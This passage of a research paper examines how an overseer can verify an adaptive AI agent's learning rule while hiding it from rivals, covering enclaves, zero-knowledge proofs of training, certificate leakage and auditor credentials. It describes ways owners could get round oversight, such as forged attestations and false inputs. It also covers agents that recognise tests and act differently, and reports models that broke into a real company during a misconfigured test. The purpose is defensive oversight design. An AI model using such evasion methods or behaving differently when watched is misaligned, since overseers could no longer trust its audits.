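The fingerprint covers the rule but not the state, so the overseer doesn't have to approve the changes the agent makes as it learns. A new learning rate or objective needs a new signature. The overseer must also be able to withdraw old signatures, or the owner could go back to a version that the overseer approved before discovering a flaw in it.

This works only if the rule and the state are clearly separate. In exponential weights, the state is a list of totals, and the loader can reject anything that isn't a number. A language-model agent's notes are harder to restrict. If the owner writes "ignore price cuts by competitors" in the notes, the agent will learn differently from then on, but its fingerprint will stay the same. For such agents, the overseer would also have to control who can write in the notes.

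Someone has to keep the list of approved fingerprints. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency that runs the grant model also keeps that list, and he prefers an independent custodian. The same concern applies to a developer that approves its own rules.

### Connecting the enclave to the agent's actions

An owner could run the approved agent in an enclave but use a different one to trade. The attestation can reveal this only if someone insists on seeing it. A marketplace could reject any offer without the enclave's signature, but a shopper who looks at a price on a website won't check for one. The owner could also run a hundred approved copies and use only the answer it likes best, so the overseer should register one counter for each agent that trades.

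If the owner feeds the enclave false sales figures, the approved rule will learn from them and the attestation will still be valid. A marketplace could sign the sales data it sends to the enclave, but nobody outside the firm can do the same for the firm's costs, so the false costs that Kolumbus and Nisan studied would go undetected.

The connection to the enclave can also fail. Attested TLS checks that an encrypted connection ends inside an enclave. *TEE Anchor* (2026) cites a high-severity flaw in this method, CVE-2026-33697.

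### Attacks on the hardware

The scheme depends on the enclave doing what its maker promises. In autumn 2025, researchers published three inexpensive physical attacks on the main enclave products.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory |
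| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Physical access | Secrecy of SGX data, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Secrecy and, on Intel machines, attestation itself |

The team at KU Leuven and its partners built the hardware for Battering RAM for less than 50 euros. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) reports that the attack also defeats the defences chipmakers added after the team's earlier BadRAM attack. Cyber Security News' *New WireTap Attack Break Server SGX To Exfiltrate Sensitive Data* reports that hobbyists could afford WireTap. Both attacks worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory.

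In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the problem to current servers with DDR5 memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign an attestation for any program, including one running outside an enclave. They also passed the check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors while running the work without protection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an estimate that the attack takes three minutes.

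The chipmakers consider these attacks outside the protection they promised. Intel responded to the first two by saying that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against people with physical access and doesn't stop them from altering data or replaying old data. It declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, but said an optional integrity mode on newer chips helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also plans no fixes for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair its memory encryption with an update, so they expect such attacks to stay practical for the foreseeable future.

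Chuang and colleagues don't list Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which both prototypes used, among the affected products. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that Nitro would withstand a similar attack.

Other attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation key on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An attacker with that secret can presumably sign false attestations in the chip's name. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports another flaw, Fabricked, that lets a malicious cloud company read the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports.

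A host may also learn something about the rule without breaking the encryption. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that traces which parts of memory a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX is using. If a learning rule has a hidden threshold, the program may use different memory once the agent crosses it, and the host could notice. The developer can reduce this leak by making the rule perform the same operations in every round.

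### Who holds the machine

These failures damage the enclave's ability to vouch for a rule more than its ability to hide one. An agent usually runs on a machine its owner owns or rents, and a rival usually can't get physical access to it. The owner often knows the rule already, so there is little need to hide it from the owner. But overseers and counterparts need protection against the owner, who might swap the approved rule for another. An owner with its own server can open the case and controls the operating system, so it could forge the attestations everyone else relies on for less than $1,000.

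Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A dishonest operator could extract secrets from its own machine and profit by trading ahead of other people's transactions without being detected.

The obvious remedy is to keep the machine away from its owner. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a protected virtual machine is running in a cloud data centre, which an ordinary attestation doesn't show. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse particular machines. Intel says that anyone relying on an attestation should understand how the machine is physically protected. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that large data centres have guards, cameras and several layers of access control. An outsider therefore can't simply walk in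 with the equipment.

Overseers and counterparts then have to trust the cloud company and its staff, who have physical access to the machine and control the software that starts it. That may be acceptable when the company has no stake in the agent's market, but it is harder to accept for a shop that competes with Amazon's retail business and would have to run its pricing agent on Amazon's servers. An overseer could require attestations from two enclaves of different makes, so an owner would have to break both to cheat. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, breaking just one enclave is enough to leak the rule, so each additional make increases that risk.

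Secrecy is weakest when a developer sells copies of its agent for customers to run on their own machines, because a rival can pose as a customer. The copies share the same learning rule, so a rival who extracts it from one copy knows it for all of them. Chuang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Secret, a network whose machines all held the same master key. They obtained the key by breaking into one machine. A developer who wants to keep the rule secret would do better to offer the agent as an online service and keep every copy on machines that customers can't reach.

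## Whether cryptographic proofs can vouch for a rule without revealing it

An owner who can open its own server can forge an enclave's attestations. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, and its security rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly rather than on the machine. An agent could use such proofs to show, after every round, that it had learned by an approved rule.

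### Committing to a step size

Suppose a pricing agent chooses between a low and a high price and keeps a weight for each, starting at 1. After each round, the marketplace publishes which price would have earned more. The agent multiplies that price's weight by $1+\eta$, where the step size $\eta$ is 0.25, and leaves the other weight unchanged. It then chooses each price with probability equal to that price's share of the total weight. The developer wants to hide the value of $\eta$ from rivals.

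| Round | Price that would have earned more | Low weight afterwards | High weight afterwards | New chance of charging high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 1 | 1.25 | 0.556 |
| 2 | High | 1 | 1.5625 | 0.610 |
| 3 | Low | 1.25 | 1.5625 | 0.556 |

Before the first round, the agent publishes a *commitment* to $\eta$. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the value from it, and binding, so that nobody can later open it to a different value. The fingerprint with an added random number in the enclave scheme was one kind of commitment. Pedersen's kind suits proofs better because it allows arithmetic on the hidden value:

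$$C = g^{\eta}\,h^{r}$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are public, $r$ is a random number that the agent keeps secret, and $C$ is the remainder after division by a large prime.

For example, suppose the prime is 23, $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, and the agent counts its step size in units of 0.05, so that 0.25 becomes 5. If $r$ is 7, then $2^5 \times 3^7 = 69{,}984$, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, so the agent publishes 18. A rival can't infer the step size from that, because a step size of 0.15 with $r = 10$ also gives 18, as does every other value from 0 to 10 units with some $r$. To claim later that its step size was 0.15, the agent would have to find the matching $r$. That is easy with a prime as small as 23, but with the numbers that real systems use, no known method can do it in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

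### Proving knowledge without showing it

The agent can prove that it knows the $\eta$ and $r$ behind its commitment without revealing either.

1. The agent picks two more random numbers, say 4 and 6, and sends $A = 2^4 \times 3^6$, which leaves a remainder of 3.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say $c = 2$.
3. The agent computes $4 + c\eta = 14$ and $6 + cr = 20$. Powers of 2 and 3 repeat every 11 steps here, so it sends only the remainders after division by 11, which are 3 and 9.
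4. The verifier checks that $2^3 \times 3^9$ and $A \times C^2$ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 6.

The verifier can't work out $\eta$ from these answers because it doesn't know the random numbers the agent added. An agent that didn't know a matching $\eta$ and $r$ could prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges, so it would usually fail. Real systems allow so many challenges that a lucky guess is practically impossible. The agent can also derive the challenge from a hash of its own message, which lets anyone check the proof later without contacting the agent.

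Similar exchanges can prove sums, products and ranges of hidden values. After each round the agent therefore publishes a commitment to its new weights and proves that the hidden values satisfy

$$W_{t+1,a} = W_{t,a}\,(1+\eta\,u_{t,a}) \ \text{ for both prices}, \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 0.3$$

where $u_{t,a}$ is 1 for the price that would have earned more and 0 for the other. If the owner switched to a step size of 0.3 in round 2, the high price's weight would become 1.625 instead of 1.5625. The owner couldn't prove that update, because the original commitment still holds 0.25.

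A second proof covers the price itself. The agent commits to a secret seed before the game, and the marketplace publishes a fresh random number each round, after the agent has committed to its weights. A hash of the seed and that number determines the random draw that sets the price, so the owner can't keep redrawing until it gets the price it wants.

The developer privately gives the overseer $\eta$ and $r$, which leaves the two sides with different knowledge.

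| | Overseer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Update formula | Knows it | Knows it |
| Step size | 0.25, checked against the commitment | Somewhere from 0 to 0.3, and the same in every round |
| Weights | Can recompute them | Knows only that each set follows correctly from the last |
| Price charged | Sees it | Sees it |

The agent must not publish its probabilities. A rival who saw the chance of a high price rise from 0.5 to 0.556 would know the odds had risen from 1 to 1.25, and could immediately work out the step size. A proof also does not stop a rival from estimating the step size by watching prices over a longer time.

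### The formula stays public

In this example, the rival knows the formula because it is part of the statement. Most practical proof systems have the same limitation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The developer writes the computation as a *circuit*, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, and uses it to derive the public keys for making and checking proofs. Only the *witness*, the secret numbers the developer feeds into the circuit, stays hidden.

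Balan and colleagues point out that proofs of training can hide the data and the final weights but not the training process, which is often a trade secret. An adaptive agent's training process is its learning rule, so a standard proof hides the agent's current state but reveals the rule, which the developer most wanted to hide.

Balan and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the proofs privately and issue certificates to the service providers, so nobody has to publish them. This would be a form of overseer-only disclosure, and it needs no new cryptography. But a counterpart would then have to trust the regulator, and the appeal of a proof is that the counterpart can check it without trusting anyone.

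### Hiding the settings inside a public family

A developer can hide more of the rule by turning parts of it into secret numbers, as the pricing agent did with its step size. The same method can hide the memory length. If the public limit is 50 rounds, the circuit includes all of the last 50 and multiplies each round's payoff by a secret 0 or 1. The proof then takes as long for a memory of two rounds as for one of 50, so a rival can't guess the length from the proving time.

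The developer can even hide which of several families the agent uses. The circuit computes the next weights under each of, say, 20 rules $F_1, \dots, F_{20}$, and keeps one result:

$$W_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{20} s_k\,F_k(W_t, u_t)$$

Each $s_k$ is a secret 0 or 1, and the agent proves that exactly one of them is 1. This would implement the idea of publishing a list of acceptable rules and keeping the choice as the secret key. The agent could switch rules by publishing a new commitment, provided the overseer received the new choice first.

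In the simplest version, proving 20 rules takes about 20 times as much computation as proving one. The extra computation should be much smaller for a neural network whose candidate rules differ only in how they use the gradient, because they all share the computationally intensive gradient calculation.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes close to this arrangement. The system lists the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and other settings in a manifest. Its proof circuit takes a hash of the manifest as a public input and checks the settings against it. Akgül and colleagues intend the settings to be public, but a developer could presumably add a random number to the manifest, publish only the hash and show the manifest to the overseer. Rivals would still learn the general method from the circuit, which is built around the AdamW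 optimiser.

### Hiding the whole program

The developer can also hide the formula by making the program part of the secret input. The public circuit then describes a simple computer instead of a learning rule. The agent commits to a program and proves that this computer ran it correctly. For each step, the circuit looks up the next instruction, fetches the numbers it needs, carries out the operation and stores the result. A rival who studies the circuit learns which instructions exist and how long a program may run, but not which program the agent uses.

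Cryptographers call such a computer a virtual machine. A *universal circuit* does the same thing without instructions, using secret switch settings to imitate any circuit up to a certain size. Valiant showed in *Universal Circuits* (1976) that a circuit able to imitate any circuit of $n$ gates needs on the order of $n \log n$ gates. For a million gates, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so hiding the program multiplies the work by roughly 20, before constant factors.

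The extra computation needed to hide a learning rule could be manageable if the rule is short. Balan and colleagues report that a system called zkDL proves a training step for a network with ten million parameters in under a second on graphics processors, and the pricing agent has only two weights. Hiding the rule would probably be impractical for a large language model, because proofs of its training are already very slow when the procedure is public.

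Hiding the program also weakens the public statement. A counterpart learns only that the agent ran the program behind the commitment, which could be harmful. The proof becomes useful once an overseer has read the program and signed the commitment, as in the enclave scheme. The counterpart still relies on the overseer's judgement, but no longer on a chipmaker or a cloud company.

### What proofs of training cost

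Proofs of training have moved from small networks to language models in about two years. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built Kaizen, which proves complete steps of gradient descent for deep networks. Later systems handled language models by proving only *LoRA* fine-tuning, which leaves a model's main weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for models with up to 13 billion parameters, using a system now called VeriLoRA. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well the finished model scores on a test, not the training steps. The figures below for Kaizen come from the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*, and those for VeriLoRA come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

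| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 s | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s | – | 14–31% of proving time |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step | Not reported | 17–31 s | 0.22–0.24 MB | 0.008 s |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished model | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB | Under 0.5 s |

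According to Xia and colleagues, proving a VeriLoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A thousand updates that would run in two to four minutes therefore take 34 to 69 hours to prove. Memory also limits what a developer can prove. When Xia and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens of text, one step took 327 seconds on a processor with 80 GB of memory and did not fit on one with 40 GB.

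The times for Verifiable Fine-Tuning look much better, but they can't be compared without knowing the size of the base model. The system can also combine the proofs from a whole run into a single proof of about 4 MB, which takes under 0.2 seconds to check. In the test most relevant to overseers, Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate and one of the optimiser's constants during training, and the proofs failed immediately.

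That system also accepts any update within a fixed distance of the exact one, because proofs work with whole numbers and have to approximate functions such as exponentials. A dishonest owner might exploit this by pushing every update in the same direction. If each update could make a weight 0.1% too large, the weight could reach about 2.7 times its correct value after a thousand updates. The pricing agent's developer can avoid this problem by specifying exactly how the rule rounds, so that only one result is correct.

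zkLLMPoT can test a 13-billion-parameter model in about 131 seconds, however long its training took. These times are less certain than the others, because Liang and colleagues timed the separate operations on artificial inputs and added them up. The proof also leaves out the update rule entirely. An overseer would learn how the model performs now, but not how it will change after its next thousand sales.

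If an agent keeps its weights fixed and learns by writing notes, the developer has to prove what the language model did with those notes. Xia and colleagues report that a prover called DeepProve handles up to 86 tokens a minute for a 270-million-parameter model, so proving a 200-token decision would take more than two minutes. They also list a claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which the vendor Attestable made in a blog post without peer review. At that speed, the proof would take about four seconds. If independent tests confirm the claim, slowness will no longer be a good reason to dismiss proofs for this kind of agent.

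### What a certificate gives away

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the truth of the statement, but the statement itself can help a rival. Suppose a rival considers 1,024 learning rules equally likely, and the agent proves a property that one in eight of them has. Only 128 candidates remain. In general, a certificate that fits a fraction $q$ of the candidates gives away

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

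bits of information. Here that is 3 of the 10 bits the rival needed. It saves the rival three tests that each halve the list, without a single round of play.

Each additional certificate can narrow down which rule an agent uses. If three independent certificates each fit one rule in eight, only two of the 1,024 rules would fit all three. Different regulators could therefore together reveal a rule, even if each asked for a proof that seemed harmless. Someone has to keep track of all the statements a developer has proved about the same rule.

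Rivals can also learn from a missing certificate. If every developer whose rule qualifies for this certificate obtains it, an agent without it must use one of the other 896 rules, which reveals only about 0.2 bits. But if seven rules in eight qualified, lacking the certificate would reveal 3 bits.

Some rules are also more likely than others. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent uses exponential weights and divides the rest equally among the other 1,023 rules. If the certificate fits exponential weights and 127 others, the rival's confidence in exponential weights rises to 89%. If a developer uses a popular rule, a certificate can therefore reveal more than the number of remaining candidates suggests.

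The count also doesn't measure what the rival can do with the information. A certificate of low swap regret may rule out most of the list, but the rival also learns from it that steering can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. A certificate that the rule is mean-based might leave hundreds of candidates and still give an exploiter all it needs for a plan like "Top, then Bottom". The developer should ask both how many rules the certificate leaves possible and how much a rival could earn after seeing it.

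### Which properties are worth certifying

The safest property to certify is that the agent has kept to one committed rule. If the circuit hides the program, this proof rules out none of the 1,024 candidates. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue for this kind of assurance in *Accountable Algorithms*, writing mainly about decisions by public bodies, such as choosing which tax returns to audit, where publishing the criteria would help people evade them.

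"Accountable Algorithms" proposes a standard called *procedural regularity*, which requires an agency, such as a tax authority, to fix its rule before it sees the cases and then apply that rule consistently. The agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to the rule and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that each decision follows from it. A court or another oversight body can examine the rule without making it public. This is close to overseer-only disclosure, although the agency is hiding its rule from taxpayers who might game it rather than from rival learners.

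For an adaptive agent, the standard of procedural regularity has to require proof that the agent applied the same learning rule to all customers, rather than proof that it treated them alike. Two customers may see different prices an hour apart because the agent learned something in between. Such a proof doesn't show that the rule is good. An agent can consistently follow a collusive rule, so an overseer still has to read it.

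A promise about future behaviour is more useful to a counterpart but harder to prove. To show that a hidden rule always cooperates with a cooperator, the agent would have to cover every possible history. If the counterpart has two actions, a circuit could check all 1,024 histories of a ten-round memory, but a 50-round memory has about $10^{15}$. The developer could instead write the promise into the public circuit, so that the agent would cooperate until the counterpart defected and only then follow the hidden rule. Rivals would learn the promise but nothing about how the agent responds to a defection.

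A regulator may care more about the objective. A pricing agent could prove that its payoffs equal its price minus its cost, multiplied by its sales, with no bonus for a competitor's high price. That reveals only that the agent pursues profit, which rivals would assume anyway, and the cost stays hidden. An auditor could also check the cost against the firm's accounts and sign a commitment to it, and the agent could prove that it used the signed figure. This would prevent the false costs that Kolumbus and Nisan studied, as long as the accounts are honest. (The same signature would work with an enclave.)

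Overseers may also want to ask questions nobody anticipated when the developer built the circuit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit as a system in which the developer first commits to the data and weights and proves that they belong together, and auditors can later request the result of any function they choose. Balan and colleagues put the cost of such audits at $108 to $8,456. In zkLLMPoT, the developer must also commit to its model before the auditor picks the test, so it can't prepare the model for the questions.

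An overseer could use this order to test a learning agent. After the agent committed to its rule, the overseer would choose a few hundred invented histories, and the agent would prove how it would respond to them. But the answers would be as useful to a rival as to an overseer. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one rule from 1,024 candidates if each answer halves the list, and a single question can be enough if the chosen function returns the step size. The developer therefore has to control who may ask questions and who sees the answers.

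## Whether overseers can be told apart from rivals

A developer who tells only overseers the learning rule, or lets only overseers question the agent, must be able to tell overseers from rivals. That is easy if the overseer is a regulator with no stake in the market and the rival is a competing shop. But one organisation may be both an overseer and a rival, and one evaluator may work for several competitors. Someone may also pose as an auditor, or an overseer's software may run on the same model as a counterpart's.

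### One organisation in both roles

A government can easily be both overseer and rival. For example, a health ministry might license a drug company's negotiating agent and then bargain with that agent over prices. If the officials who read the agent's learning rule shared it with the officials who buy the drugs, the ministry could steer the agent towards a discount.

AI laboratories have already acted as overseers of their competitors. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models (OpenAI, 2025). *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that both companies used public developer interfaces, although each relaxed some safety filters for the other. Anthropic's team could not run tests that needed a model's private reasoning text. The exercise shows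 that rivals can usefully test each other's models, but it doesn't show that they can safely share a learning rule, because neither company gave the other much that a customer couldn't already get.

That summer, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for an alleged breach of contract. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, says that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer its models or use them to build competing ones. OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing, and how they handled prompts about self-harm and defamation. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify.

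A competitor can use a prompt about self-harm to check a model's safety or to build a better product. Anthropic's exception depends on the purpose of a query, which nobody can determine from the query alone. An agent's developer would face the same difficulty with any overseer that is also a competitor.

### One evaluator for several rivals

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well unreleased AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026 it worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google at the same time. It is small for that role, with roughly 45 employees according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* and about 35 according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

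One of Irregular's tests went wrong for all four clients. The firm's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company for the models to attack, without noticing that the name matched a real internet domain. The test environment had internet access by mistake, and in a handful of runs models broke into the real company's systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incidents happened in May, Irregular told the developers in late July, and the four companies then disclosed them separately over seven weeks.

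By its own account, Irregular has no evidence that any customer's data leaked. The incident concerned containment rather than secrecy, but one mistake by a shared evaluator affected four competitors at once. If Irregular had held each competitor's learning rule, a single break-in could have exposed all four rules.

Sharing an evaluator also had an advantage here. Globes reports that Anthropic discovered the problem first, and Irregular could then check whether the same test had affected its other clients. Four separate evaluators might have taken longer to notice that the incidents were connected. But Irregular's duties to its clients also slowed public warnings. In August it declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), and it held back its own account until all the relevant customers had commented.

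Knowledge can also pass between competitors without anyone leaking a document. An auditor who has seen why one company's pricing agent is hard to exploit may use that knowledge to advise the next client, perhaps without realising it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on the other services an auditor may sell, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also notes that many experts own shares in AI companies, so excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

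A waiting period protects a learning rule only if the agent stops using the rule before the period ends. An auditor who learns that an agent uses exponential weights with a step size of 0.25 could still remember it a year later.

### Counting the recipients

The earlier estimate of leaks among individual readers extends to whole organisations. If each of $k$ recipients leaks it with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

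$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is 18% for 10 recipients and 45% for 30.

Shared staff or systems break the independence assumption, and they can lower or raise the chance of at least one leak. Suppose half of each recipient's 2% risk comes from a contractor that stores the file for all of them. A leak at the contractor would expose every copy at once, so the chance of at least one leak among 30 recipients falls from 45% to about 27%. If the contractor instead has a 5% chance of leaking in addition to each recipient's own 2% risk, the chance of at least one leak rises to 22% for 10 recipients and 48% for 30.

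When several competitors share an evaluator, all of their learning rules are much more likely to leak. If four developers each use a separate evaluator with a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that all four rules leak is about one in six million. If they share one such evaluator and a break-in exposes every file, that chance is 2%. Each developer's own risk is the same in both cases, so no single developer has a reason to avoid the shared evaluator, although a regulator concerned about the whole market does.

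Developers can reduce the number of readers with enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs, but at least one overseer still has to read the rule.

### Impostors

A rival could also pretend to be an overseer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent process a patient's claim. If neither can verify the other, a third party's agent could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims. A rival could similarly write to a developer as a regulator's testing agent and ask for the current settings.

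*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that agents often use a person's account through an ordinary web browser, so outside services can't see that an agent is acting. A shop visited this way can't tell whether the visitor is a customer, an auditor's agent or a competitor's agent.

### Overseers and counterparts on the same model

In the 2025 exercise, a program built on Claude Opus 4 did much of Anthropic's testing by holding thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Claude Opus 4 also judged the results, and it was one of the models being tested. Bowman and colleagues hid each model's identity from the judge, though models occasionally named themselves.

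In that case the overseer shared a model with an agent it was judging. Disclosure raises a different worry, that the overseer may share a model with a *counterpart*. This alone doesn't leak the rule, because two programs can run on the same model without seeing each other's files. The rule could leak if the programs shared a memory, or if the model's provider kept the overseer's conversations and trained a later model on them. An overseer should therefore forbid both before it gives a learning rule to a model it doesn't control.

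Overseers and rivals are also harder to tell apart by their behaviour when they use the same model. If an auditor and a rival both ask it to design tests for a pricing agent, they will probably get similar tests.

### The dilemma of testing

An auditor's test can look exactly like a rival's. The exploiter described earlier found a follow-the-leader agent's memory length by playing action a for 50 rounds and then action b until the agent changed. An auditor checking the memory length in the developer's file would do the same.

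If the agent recognises overseers and treats them differently, an auditor learns only how it behaves toward auditors, as happened to inspectors when Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. But if it treats everyone alike, a rival can run the auditor's tests and get the same answers.

The Irregular incident is some evidence that an agent's beliefs about a test may affect what it does. OpenAI blames a misconfigured environment for the internet access, and Irregular says the models mistook a real company for part of their exercise. The models might plausibly have behaved differently had they known the target was real, but nobody ran that comparison.

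Testing a copy of the agent away from the market avoids much of the dilemma. The overseer can then see things that rivals can't, even though the agent treats everyone alike. But the copy needs realistic counterparts, and it might recognise an artificial setting. Irregular allows controlled internet access in some of its tests, arguing that a sealed environment is less realistic.

The overseer can check for such tricks by sending unannounced test customers to the live agent and comparing its replies with those of the copy. Suppose the owner uses a different rule in one out of twenty dealings, and the reply is visibly different each time. Sixty test purchases would then have about a 95% chance of catching the owner. A rival can also make sixty purchases, but it has no copy to compare the replies with. The dilemma is therefore worst for an overseer who doesn't know the rule and has to discover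 everything by testing the live agent.

An agent that learns will also learn from test purchases. Sixty of them would have little effect on an agent that stores a million purchases, but they would replace all the experience of one that stores only the last 50. To predict the agent's replies, the overseer would have to feed the same purchases to the copy.

### How long a rival can pass as a customer

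A developer could try to spot rivals by their unusual behaviour. *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) studies how well this works when the hostile player tries to look harmless. In its main example, a client sends requests to a server. An attacker wins once the server is processing two of its requests at the same time. Real clients sometimes cause this by accident. The server sees every move and knows how real clients behave on average.

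They measure how far the attacker gives itself away by comparing the probability of each possible run of the game, $\gamma$, under the two kinds of player:

$$D=\sum_{\gamma} P_{\text{hostile}}(\gamma)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{hostile}}(\gamma)}{P_{\text{ordinary}}(\gamma)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ of the attacker's behavior from an ordinary player's is zero if the two behave identically. The chance that an ordinary player would produce $n$ runs like the attacker's is roughly $e^{-nD}$.

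Karabag and colleagues list a probability of 0.5 that a real client makes a first request in a given step, and 0.1 that it immediately follows with another. An attacker that sends requests at every step therefore behaves as only 5% of real clients would. A more careful attacker copies the real clients who happen to overload the server.

| Attacker | Server | $e^{-D}$ for one run | Runs until the chance falls below 1% |
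|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a request at every step | Accepts every request | 0.05 | 2 |
| Copies real clients who overload the server | Accepts every request | 0.57 | 9 |
| Copies real clients who overload the server | Refuses each request once | 0.14 | 3 |

The careful attacker lasts longer because about 57% of real clients' runs overload a server that accepts everything. When the server refuses each request once, fewer real clients overload it, so the attacker has less cover. Karabag and colleagues likewise found that a server exposes attackers sooner if it adapts its replies to the situation than if it accepts or refuses at random.

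The game contains no learning rules, but its logic should also apply to a rival probing an agent. The quick memory test, which plays 50 a's in a row, would stand out, because a counterpart choosing a or b at random with equal probability would produce that run about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. A rival could avoid detection for much longer if it learned from purchases that customers make anyway.

The rival may not need to interact with the agent. Karabag and colleagues give a method by which a hostile player learns its opponent's policy using only recordings of ordinary players. The number of recordings that guarantees success grows exponentially with some of the requirements, but the method worked in a small simulated chase. The method assumes that the opponent's policy never changes, so an agent that keeps learning would be a harder target.

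This kind of detection has two larger weaknesses for telling rivals from overseers. A rival can spread its tests over many accounts, so the agent sees only one run from each. The method also compares each tester with ordinary customers, and an auditor's tests look unusual by that standard too. If the rival imitates an auditor perfectly, $D$ is zero and no number of runs will distinguish them, so the agent would need some other evidence of who is asking.

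### Credentials for agents and their owners

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that each running copy of an AI system carry an ID. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could include other information, such as safety certifications or past incidents. Encrypted connections guard against an attacker altering an ID on its way to the recipient, and digital signatures guard against forging one in someone else's name. An attacker might also attach a genuine ID to the wrong system, which existing standards for binding a record to a piece of content could address.

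South and colleagues add a way for an agent to prove whom it works for. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind the "log in with" buttons on many websites. They intended it for people who send agents to book travel or manage accounts, but an audit could use the same steps.

1. The auditor logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token naming the auditor.
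2. The auditor registers its testing agent and receives a second token that describes the agent.
3. The auditor signs a *delegation token* that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The developer checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether anyone has withdrawn the permission, and only then answers.

These tokens prove that a particular auditor sent the agent. The developer still needs to know whether that auditor is entitled to see the rule. Only the regulator can confirm this, for example by publishing a list of approved auditors. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly describes guidance that every agent's identity should appear in an authoritative registry with a named owner.

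Credentials would also help identify rivals. If a marketplace required every trading agent to name its owner, a competitor with twelve accounts would appear as one customer with twelve runs, which is enough to expose even the careful attacker described above. But Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit systems without IDs, and under that policy a rival could go without one. It could also trade through a subsidiary.

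Other work tries to limit the damage when the wrong party obtains a credential. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes payment systems in which a signed authorisation covers a single transaction, and proposes checking an agent's authority again each time it acts. A developer could likewise accept an auditor's credential for one test on one day. In some of the systems that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys, a custodian holds the real credentials and carries out approved requests, so no one can steal them from the agent. The survey also describes a system in which an agent keeps its access as long as any one chain of authorisation remains valid. Applying this rule to overseers could be dangerous, because an auditor who joins a competitor might lose one regulator's approval but keep access through another's.

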